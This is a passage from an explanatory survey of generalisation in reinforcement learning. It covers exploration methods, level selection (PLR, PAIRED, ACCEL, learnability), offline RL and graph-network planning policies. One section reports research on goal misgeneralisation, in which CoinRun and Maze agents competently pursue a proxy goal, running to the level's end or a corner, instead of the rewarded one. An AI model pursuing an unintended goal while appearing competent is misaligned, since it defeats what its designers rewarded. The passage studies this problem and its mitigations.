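| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
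| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

In Maze and Heist, ExpGen scores far above a blind agent, whereas augmentation and separate value networks had barely beaten one. In BigFish and Plunder, the gains come from IDAAC, and exploring adds almost nothing. Some of the gain in Heist comes from better play overall, since ExpGen also raised PPO's score on the training levels from 6.1 to 9.4.

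Maze and Heist also suit ExpGen because a wrong turn only wastes time and the reward is the same however late the agent reaches it. In a game where one wrong step is fatal, handing control to an explorer could be worse than acting on an uncertain guess. Zisselman and colleagues raise this as a safety concern and suggest adding an ensemble that estimates advantages, so that the agent can rule out actions that look dangerous. ExpGen also requires eleven networks. A version with a single network, trained on a mixture of game points and exploration reward, beat PPO in Maze but did worse than ExpGen.

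### Exploring during training

Exploration during training can help in a different way. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a table of values on a 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal at the other end of the same edge. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

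They compared two ways of exploring. One agent took its best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The other added a bonus for actions it had seldom tried, choosing the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $N(s,a)$ counts how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$, $t$ is the total number of steps so far, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Both agents quickly learned the best path from the training corner. Only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best path from the test corner, because it had kept visiting cells that the training task doesn't require.

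Jiang and colleagues argue that something similar happens in Procgen. On a new level, an agent makes small mistakes and ends up in situations a good player would have avoided. An agent that explored widely has learned how to recover from such situations, which an agent that practised only the best route has never experienced.

Counting visits is useless when almost every image is new, so EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble) estimates how unsure the agent is. It has to separate uncertainty that more practice can reduce from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or hidden information. For example, two Ninja levels with the same opening can have different values, and no amount of practice on the opening will remove that spread. An agent that sought out aleatoric uncertainty would keep returning to states where it has nothing left to learn.

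EDE therefore uses one shared network with several separate outputs, called value heads, each of which predicts a distribution of returns. If two heads both predict a return of either 0 or 10 with equal probability, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because their predictions match, even though the return itself is uncertain. If one head predicts 4 with certainty and the other predicts 6 with certainty, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and more experience should resolve it. EDE adds a bonus only for epistemic uncertainty, which it measures by the disagreement between heads. It also runs many copies of the agent with bonuses of different sizes, so that some keep exploring after others have settled on a good policy.

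Trained on 200 easy Procgen levels, EDE had a median score on new levels almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-learning method it builds on, and an average score close to IDAAC's. Scores on new levels were significantly lower when Jiang and colleagues gave the bonus for both kinds of uncertainty together.

Better exploration can also raise test scores by making training more effective, and the Procgen results don't separate this from better transfer. Faster learning clearly accounts for part of EDE's success in Crafter, a survival game, where it scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for a similar agent with ordinary exploration. Crafter creates a new world for every episode from a practically unlimited supply, so its scores don't measure overfitting to a small set of training worlds.

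### Reachable and unreachable states

In the grid example, some sequence of actions leads from the training start to the test corner, so a tabular agent can learn the right action there by practice. The states of a new Procgen level cannot be reached from the training levels, so an agent cannot learn the right actions for them directly by practising on those levels.

Jiang and colleagues suppose that a network may represent an unreachable state much like a reachable one, so practice on one helps with the other. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They built a small cross-shaped world where the agent must reach the centre. Each of the four training instances has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. The agent can also move directly from the end of one arm to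 the next.

On the best routes, colour predicts the action perfectly, so the agent might always go down when the background is red and left when it is blue. A PPO agent solved all four instances but failed when the background was white. If the agent also practises from the other arms, it sees every colour with every correct action, so colour no longer predicts the action. An agent trained this way also handled the white background. The extra states work like data augmentation, except that the designer doesn't have to know in advance that colour is irrelevant.

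This account fits the cross better than recovery from mistakes does. With a white background, the PPO agent's trouble begins in its starting position, before it has moved. In a large game the two effects can occur together, and current experiments don't show how much each contributes.

Extra states also have a drawback, according to Weltevrede and colleagues. When an agent explores, it takes actions its policy would not, and often reaches states whose values it estimates poorly. Bootstrapping from those estimates produces wrong targets for the states it has just visited, and a network may fit these targets by learning new accidental patterns. They tested this in Four Rooms, a grid of connected rooms where the doorways, goal and starting position vary. Adding random steps to a DQN agent's stored experience slightly improved its performance in unseen layouts but increased the error of its value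 estimates.

Their method, Explore-Go, aims to get the variety without the errors. Each training episode begins with an exploration phase of random length. The agent then treats the state it has reached as a new starting state, plays normally from there, and learns only from this second part. Because it follows its own policy after the exploration phase, it learns what that policy achieves from each unusual position. This also makes the method suitable for PPO, which needs data from the policy being trained. Witty and colleagues had used a crude form of the same idea, beginning Amidar episodes with 50 random actions.

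With 200 training layouts, Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on unreachable layouts of Four Rooms. Weltevrede and colleagues also compared it with the part of EDE that runs copies with different bonuses. The EDE component visited more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but it had larger value errors and did worse on new layouts. So the amount of exploration alone does not determine how well a policy transfers. The comparison does not prove that more accurate values caused the better transfer, because the two methods also differ in which states they train on and how often.

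The evidence from Procgen is weaker. *Explore-Go*, the paper that introduced the method, reports no clear difference from PPO on new levels in 11 of the 16 games. The method may have hurt in Chaser and Ninja, and may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, where objects move by themselves, so the screen changes even if the player hardly moves. The paper's explanation is that its exploration agent was poor at finding new situations in the other games.

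Practising on more states of the same levels, like image augmentation, does not prevent an agent from memorising layouts. An agent that practises from every cell of 200 mazes could still memorise a complete set of directions for each one.

### Copying a policy into several networks

A trained agent can supply data for training any number of fresh networks. Lyle and colleagues had found that a fresh network trained to copy an agent's policy sometimes does better than the original on unseen levels. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) asked what data the copies should learn from and how many copies to train.

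Their theory concerns problems with a symmetry. In the main example, a robot arm has to bring its hand to a goal, and its shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around that goal. The training instances place the shoulder at a few evenly spaced points, and the test instances place it anywhere. If the original policy is optimal in training, the average of $m$ copies falls short of the best return on new instances by at most

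$$K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

with high probability. Here $\kappa$ measures how far a new position can be from the nearest training position, and $K$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the task, the network and the data. The second term shrinks because the copies start from different random weights, so some of their errors on unfamiliar inputs cancel out. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and, like the theorem of Chapman and colleagues, holds only if the discount factor is low enough.

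Experiments with ordinary networks followed the same pattern. The values of $\kappa$ in this table are for rotations in a plane, and the returns are for a single copy.

| Training positions | $\kappa$ | Return in training | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

With four training positions, averaging 10 copies raised the return in new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. Training returns stayed the same.

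Weltevrede and colleagues then turned to Four Rooms, which has no such symmetry. The original agent, trained with PPO and Explore-Go, scored 0.92 on training layouts and 0.74 on new ones. An ensemble of ten copies did better than a single copy on every dataset tested, and copies trained on varied states did better than copies trained only on the agent's usual routes. The best results came from ten copies trained on data the agent collected from starting points chosen by an exploration policy. This ensemble did significantly better than the original agent on new layouts, and collecting the data took only about 12% more steps than the agent's own training.

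Variety in the training states helps only if the training targets are good. Half of one dataset came from an exploration policy that ignored the goal. This data helped copies that learned the original agent's action probabilities in each state, because those probabilities remained sensible in the states the explorer reached. It considerably harmed copies that imitated the recorded actions, since half of those actions were the explorer's.

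### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience and can't explore to fill gaps in its data. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mediratta and colleagues as evidence that current offline methods generalise poorly to new instances. That study also suggested that behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, generalises to them about as well as the best offline methods.

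Most offline methods are pessimistic. They lower the value estimates of actions that the data do not cover, because bootstrapping would otherwise spread overestimates that the agent cannot correct. Some researchers blamed this pessimism for poor generalisation and tried to make it milder. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the size of the reductions matters less than their consistency across equivalent situations.

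For example, suppose that in two equivalent levels going left is worth 1.0 and going right 0.5. Subtracting 10 from every estimate makes them all badly wrong, but left is still valued 0.5 above right, and the estimates are still the same in both levels. Suppose instead that the data contain few left turns in the second level, so the method lowers only the estimate for going left there, from 1.0 to 0.6. Left still has the higher estimate in both levels, so the policy is perfect in training. But to fit these estimates, the network has to distinguish the two levels, much as it did to predict the length of a Ninja level.

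They prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks that learn a given set of pessimistic values. If the values respect the symmetry of the problem and separate good actions from bad ones clearly enough, the policy is optimal on new instances with high probability, however large the pessimism. If the values break the symmetry, the policy can do arbitrarily worse, even when the pessimism is mild. In the rotating-arm task, symmetric values kept performance close to optimal even when the pessimism was ten times the highest possible return, while with asymmetric values performance fell as the pessimism grew.

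A dataset rarely covers equivalent situations equally, so some correction is usually necessary. The most effective correction tested was a consistency loss like that of DrAC, which trains the policy to act alike in rotated versions of the same situation. It worked better than adding rotated copies to the dataset and training as usual.

Someone collecting such a dataset has to decide whether to record more levels or more play on each level. In the arm experiments, going from four to eight training positions raised the return in new positions from 0.78 to 1.11. In a harder version, where the arm's starting pose also varied, recording extra episodes from random poses in the same four instances raised it from 0.39 to 0.49. Both kinds of data helped, but the tasks differ and neither experiment held the total amount of data fixed, so the results don't show which kind helps more for the same amount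 of data.

*Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) found that varied demonstrations helped generalisation more than near-optimal ones. Its agents also later learned by trial and error, so the result is not purely about offline learning. It concerns the quality of the recorded play more than the number of levels.

The theoretical bounds that count each instance as one data point tighten only with more instances. More play on the same levels can still improve the trained policy, as the extra poses did for the arm, but it cannot show the agent a rule that those levels don't reveal.

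## Choosing training instances, and regularities they share by accident

Adding levels to a training set helps only if the agent can learn something from them that it could not learn from the old ones. In most of the experiments so far, a generator drew the levels at random, so the experimenter chose the number of levels but not their content. Robotics researchers had to think about content early, because they often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real machine.

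### Domain randomisation

No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can overfit to the simulator's errors. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's settings, such as friction, masses, lighting or surface colours, from episode to episode. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that if the simulated images vary enough, real images may look like another variation to the network. On real images it was accurate to 1.5 cm, enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene.

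Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise its average return over the simulated environments, just as in training on a set of game levels. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the developer needs many different environments and a full record of what happens in each. They studied simulated robots in a setting where only a total score is available from some environments. Their method used those scores to adjust the reward function in the other environments, and the resulting policies did about as well in new environments as those trained by domain randomisation with full access to both groups.

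Domain randomisation can fail if reality lies outside the simulated range. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), practitioners first build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it, so that the random settings cover real-world variation. But even a wide enough range may contain very few useful cases. If each cell of a grid holds a block with probability 1/4, a straight wall of ten blocks in a particular position appears in about one level in a million. An agent trained on randomly placed blocks therefore gets almost no practice in mazes, even though the generator could produce any maze.

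### Prioritised level replay

Prioritised level replay (PLR) leaves the generator alone and changes only how often the agent plays each level. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, score a level after each episode by how wrong the value function was along the way:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big|\sum_{k \ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k\Big|$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\delta_k$ is the temporal-difference error at step $k$, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of later errors. PPO already computes the inner sum as its advantage estimate.

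Suppose a level's only reward is 10 points at the end. If the agent always fails there, the value function learns to predict zero, and its errors are small. They are also small if the agent always succeeds. The errors are large when the agent has only begun to succeed, so levels at the edge of its ability score higher.

The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{n-n_i}{\sum_j (n-n_j)}$$

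The level with the highest score has rank 1, $n$ is the number of episodes so far, and $n_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. The second term brings back levels whose scores are out of date. On Procgen, both $\beta$ and $\rho$ were 0.1, which gives the top-ranked level 1,024 times the score-based weight of the next one. About 90% of replays therefore go to whichever level currently has the highest score. The 10% that come from the second term still matter, because selecting levels by score alone brought no gain.

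After training on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game, PLR scored 28% higher on new levels than PPO with uniform sampling, about the same improvement as the augmentation method UCB-DrAC. PLR made no difference in Maze (5.5 with either sampling method) and almost none in Heist (2.9 against 2.8). Using PLR and UCB-DrAC together raised the average by 76%, though Dodgeball and BigFish account for most of that. In the other 14 games the average gain was about 30%.

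Results from a grid-world game with obstructed mazes are clearer evidence that the choice of levels can matter more than their number. An agent using PLR with 6,000 training levels did better on new levels than one that sampled uniformly from about four billion. The replayed levels also became harder as training went on, although the algorithm was given no information about their difficulty.

### PAIRED and ACCEL

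PLR can only choose among levels that a generator has already produced. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program to build the levels. The difficulty is deciding what to reward this builder for. Suppose it can choose between three levels:

| Level | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
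| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maze | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A builder rewarded for low returns would wall off the goal, and the agent would learn nothing. Rewarding the builder for regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own, would lead it to choose a maze that can be solved but that the agent still does poorly on.

Since nobody knows the best possible return on a new level, Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. This agent, the antagonist, plays the same levels as the protagonist, which is the agent they want to train. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return over several attempts minus the protagonist's average return. The builder and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. If quick solutions earn more, the builder does best by making the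 easiest levels that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The levels therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents in hand-designed mazes, where an agent sees only the cells around it. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a return-minimising builder and 0% for agents trained on random blocks. In a second maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials.

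A level builder that learns by trial and error is hard to train. ACCEL, introduced by Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, makes small random edits to existing levels instead. It stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high, trains the agent on some of them, then edits those levels by adding or removing a few blocks or moving the goal. It stores an edited level if the agent's estimated regret on it is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produces complicated mazes.

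ACCEL edits levels on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret. This is often false for mazes, where one extra block can close the only route, but the method can still work if only some edits are useful, because it discards the rest. In mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than the training levels, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained with a version of PLR. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

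In a second test, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross ground with stumps, pits and rough patches. On a standard hard course, ACCEL solved 65% of episodes and PLR 21%. On a set of extremely difficult courses, both methods usually failed, with ACCEL solving 12% and PLR 1%.

### What minimax regret promises

PAIRED and ACCEL both aim for a policy whose worst regret on any level $c$ is as small as possible:

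$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{c}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, c)$$

This is called a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if some policy succeeds on every solvable level, a minimax regret policy does too, provided that the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated. For example, suppose success earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed, and failure earns 0. A policy that always succeeds has a regret of at most 0.4, whereas failing on even one solvable level means a regret of at least 0.6. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret therefore succeeds on every solvable level. If a slow success earned only 0.1, this argument would fail.

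The guarantee applies to every level the builder can make, including ones that random sampling would almost never produce. It holds at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the builder can do better by changing its behaviour alone. For PAIRED, the builder and antagonist must also be doing as well as they can together. Training is not guaranteed to reach such a point.

In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that PAIRED failed in a car-racing game. The builder found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, the protagonist learned to drive badly even on simple tracks, and the tracks became simpler over time. Training on random tracks worked better than PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) improved PAIRED enough to match replay-based methods, partly by rewarding the builder and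 both agents for behaving more randomly.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also extended the theory to PLR. Ordinary PLR trains on new random levels as well as replayed ones, and training on the random ones moves the policy away from the minimax solution. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $p$ of training uses replayed levels, the policy's worst regret at equilibrium is within $2(1-p)$ of the minimum. At $p = 0.5$ this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. They therefore changed PLR to use new levels only for scoring. On 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, the new version beat ordinary PLR, although it trained on half as much driving.

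Even a true minimax regret policy can be poor on most levels. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a T-shaped maze with a goal hidden at the end of one arm. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong one loses 1, so the agent can do no better than an average of 0, and its regret cannot fall below 1. Other levels are ordinary mazes with a visible solution worth 0.9. An agent that hasn't learned to solve these has a regret of at most 0.9, so a regret-maximising builder keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

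Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds. After the first, it holds the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations that arise in the T-mazes, then looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels, and it repeats this process in later rounds. In tests where some regret was impossible to remove, agents trained this way kept improving after ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

### When estimated regret misleads

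PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the agent's highest return so far on the level minus its value estimate, averaged over the episode. If the agent has never solved a level, its highest return there is zero, so MaxMC is about zero even if the true regret is as large as it can be. Another estimate, positive value loss, averages the amounts by which outcomes were better than predicted, and it depends on the current policy in a similar way.

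Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both regret estimates on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent had already mastered. Positive value loss did a little better, but it also scored many solved levels highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value estimates were poor because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Selecting levels by regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it exactly.

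They propose a simpler score, learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, this is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

Learnability is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves. Their algorithm runs the agent on thousands of random levels without training it, keeps the levels with the highest learnability, trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, then repeats the search. It outperformed random sampling, PLR and ACCEL in all four test domains. They measured robustness by sampling 10,000 solvable levels, finding each agent's worst ones, and retesting the agent on those so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't affect the result.

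Selecting levels by learnability requires a clear definition of success and gives up the minimax guarantee. A level that the agent always fails scores zero, however important it is. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) nevertheless selects its levels this way, citing these results. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) look for better estimates of regret instead.

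### Training on millions of tasks

The largest experiments combine selection with very large numbers of tasks. In DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, agents move around a simulated three-dimensional world and play games such as hide and seek or finding a particular object. Each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 landscapes. A filter removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. On new generated tasks, the agents met the low bar of earning at least some reward in all but a handful, which people could not solve either.

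DeepMind's AdA (2023) uses a later version of XLand with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The agent has a large memory and gets several attempts at each new task, so it can work out hidden rules by experiment while its weights stay fixed. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did. Selecting training tasks at the edge of the agent's ability helped, and so did drawing them from a pool of 25 billion instead of 200 million.

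Kinetix, which researchers at Oxford released in 2024, generates two-dimensional physics puzzles in which the player operates motors and thrusters to make two shapes touch. An agent trained on tens of millions of random puzzles, selected by learnability, could solve hand-designed puzzles it had never seen. Training this agent further on a particular puzzle also worked better than training from scratch, and solved some puzzles that training from scratch never did.

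These results show that training on a huge, varied set of tasks can produce policies that work on new ones. The test tasks used the same objects, physics and types of goal as the training tasks, so the results provide little evidence of how the policies would perform on tasks that break a pattern common to all the training tasks.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Agents trained on 16,000 levels solved nearly as many new levels as training levels, but they could have learned either to get the coin or to run to the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and pits, but they generally ran past the coin to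 the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one the reward describes. This differs from memorising, where the agent becomes incompetent. In a small grid world, they used an agent's path to estimate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule. The probability was over 99.9% for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, but 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

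More levels of the same kind would not have helped. In every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the end" require the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training rewards cannot distinguish them, whether there are 200 levels or 100,000. The theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap still hold, but they apply only to new levels with the coin at the end, where both policies do equally well. Which policy the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with the network and training algorithm used.

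*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a run with 100,000 training levels. When the coin was in a different place than in training, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may arise because an agent that avoids monsters and lava passes more coins and picks some up by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 0.1 of a possible 10 points on average in training, because it would still hit the coin by accident in roughly half of the levels where it was placed at random. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was also enough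 to train agents that got coins anywhere in the level.

In Maze, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another version, agents trained to reach a yellow line were tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice is consistent with the training levels, which never show whether colour or shape matters.

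Langosco and colleagues also found that the policy and the value function had learned different things. In CoinRun, the agent's value estimates were high near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But the policy did not seem to be aiming for the wall, because when they made it passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the place with the highest value estimates.

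### Finding the levels that separate two goals

In the coin experiment, the experimenters knew which accidental pattern to break. Usually nobody knows this, so it would help if an algorithm could find the levels that break the pattern. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined whether selecting levels by regret can do this.

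A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ in average training return. Training is never perfect, so if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce such an agent. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an agent can score within 0.01 of the optimum in training and still fail on most levels after deployment, if most of those levels are distinguishing.

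Minimax regret depends only on the levels where the policy's regret is highest, however rare they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same space. This bound assumes that the agent can observe everything about the level, and it is weaker when some information is hidden, as in the T-maze.

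The experiments used three grid-world games in which a mouse explores a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, and in the third the mouse needs keys to open chests. Domain randomisation drew new levels from the generator throughout training, so the number of levels was practically unlimited. Even so, agents reliably learned the true goal in the corner and chest games only when the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10%. In the dish game 1% was enough, close to the 2% that had worked in CoinRun.

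Regret-based selection needed fewer distinguishing levels. When 1% of levels in the corner game were distinguishing, all the versions of PLR and ACCEL learned to find the cheese, and some still did with smaller shares. The algorithms chose distinguishing levels much more often than the generator produced them, because a mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret there. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret, computed by solving each maze. It was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

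The results were less reliable when regret was estimated from the agent's own past returns. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the chest game. Distinguishing levels in this game have many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high return on them by chance. Its best past return is therefore low, and the estimate misses most of the regret. Learnability might have a similar weakness, because it is zero on any level where the agent always runs past the cheese, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test it.

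PLR also cannot replay a level that never appears, so it doesn't help if the generator always puts the cheese in the corner. ACCEL can solve this problem if its edits can move the cheese. With such edits, the agent learned the true goal even when the generator never put the cheese anywhere else. The designer therefore doesn't have to know which pattern is accidental, but does have to let the cheese move and make sure the reward is still correct when it does.

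## Training on small problems and solving larger ones

Training instances can also share an upper limit on size. If an agent has practised with at most seven blocks, several policies may fit its rewards equally well, and the agent cannot tell from those rewards which policies would also work with twenty. Transfer to larger problems is useful because small problems are easy to generate and solve, while practical ones, such as planning a city's deliveries, are often large.

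Procgen draws every maze with the same number of pixels, whatever its size, so the same network can accept both small and large mazes. Many planning problems aren't given as images. In Blocksworld, where blocks stand in towers on a table, a state is a list of facts such as "A is on B". Five blocks allow 20 facts of this form, and ten allow 90. A network with 20 inputs, each with its own weights, can't accept the other 70. Building it with 90 inputs doesn't help if the extra 70 are always zero during training, because their weights then keep their random starting values. The number of possible moves also grows with the number of blocks, so a fixed list of outputs has the same problem.

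### One set of weights for every object

Graph neural networks avoid fixed lists. In the version that Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, used for planning, each object $o$ has a list of 64 numbers, $f(o)$, which starts at zero. In each round, every true fact $q$ produces a message $m_{q,o}$ for each object it mentions, and the object's numbers change to

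$$f_{i+1}(o) = U\big(f_i(o),\ \mathrm{agg}\{m_{q,o} : q \text{ mentions } o\}\big)$$

All objects share the small network $U$. Each type of fact has its own small network for computing messages, so "A is on B" and "Y is on Z" use the same weights. $\mathrm{agg}$, for example a maximum, combines any number of messages. A larger problem therefore needs more copies of these computations but no new weights. After 30 rounds, the network scores each possible next state by comparing the objects' numbers before and after the move, so it can choose among any number of moves.

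Attention in transformers also applies the same learned parameters to any number of objects. It takes a weighted average over the objects, with weights proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If the one object that matters has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0, its weight is 94% among ten objects but only 13% among a thousand. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, suspect that this effect explains why a transformer did badly in their tests. In a parcel-delivery problem called Logistics, it solved none of 20 large instances, while a comparable network that used a smooth maximum solved 15.

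### General policies

Planning researchers call a policy general if it solves every instance of a problem family. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained their policies with a policy-gradient method related to PPO, using states drawn uniformly from all the states of small instances. PPO itself and learning from longer stretches of the agent's own play both worked worse. The table shows results for seven of their ten families, with a policy that takes the most probable move that doesn't return to a visited state.

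| Problem | Training instances | Test instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, several towers | 4–7 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 26 of 26 |
| Gripper: carry balls to another room | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic: operate a lift | up to 8 floors | up to 59 floors | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall: visit cells of a grid | up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
| Reward: collect items among obstacles | grids 3–10 cells wide | grids 15–25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
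| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | up to 4 nuts | up to 12 nuts | 15 of 22 |
| Logistics: deliver parcels by truck and plane | fewer reachable states | more reachable states | 8 of 22 |

A short rule shows why Blocksworld is possible. One general strategy is to put every block on the table and then build the target towers from the bottom up. A policy without memory needs a version that depends only on the current state, or it would take down the towers it had begun to build. Call a block settled if it is where the goal requires and every block beneath it is settled too. The rule is then:

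1. If a block with nothing on top can move to its final place, on the table or on a settled block, move it there.
2. Otherwise, take an unsettled block from the top of a tower and put it on the table.

Suppose B is on C, C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. B cannot go to its final place because C is not yet in its own, so B goes to the table. C then moves to the table, which is its final place, B goes onto C, and A goes onto B.

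The rule never gets stuck. If an unsettled block is above the table, the top block of its tower is unsettled too and can move. If all the unsettled blocks are on the table, at least one of them can go onto a settled block. Each block moves at most twice, so $n$ blocks need at most $2n$ moves, and the argument holds for any $n$.

A graph network can determine which blocks are settled if it starts at the table and checks one level higher in each round. With 30 rounds, it can check towers about 30 blocks high. The experiments don't show whether the network learned this rule, but its plans were short. On the 16 test problems for which an exact planner found the shortest solution, the policy took 450 steps in total, compared with 448 for the shortest plans.

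In *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Blocksworld problems with up to 20 blocks. It solved all 90 test problems, the largest with 488 blocks. The agent runs a short search from the current state, keeping only states in which some fact is true for the first time in that search. A Q-network then chooses one of these states, and the agent jumps to it without backtracking. The agent solved all 30 of the hardest problems, while a policy that chose single moves solved 16.

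Across ten problem families, the jumping agent solved 668 of 900 problems, while LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 586. The agent's figure is slightly inflated because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five saved versions of the network and reported the best result.

### What graph networks cannot express

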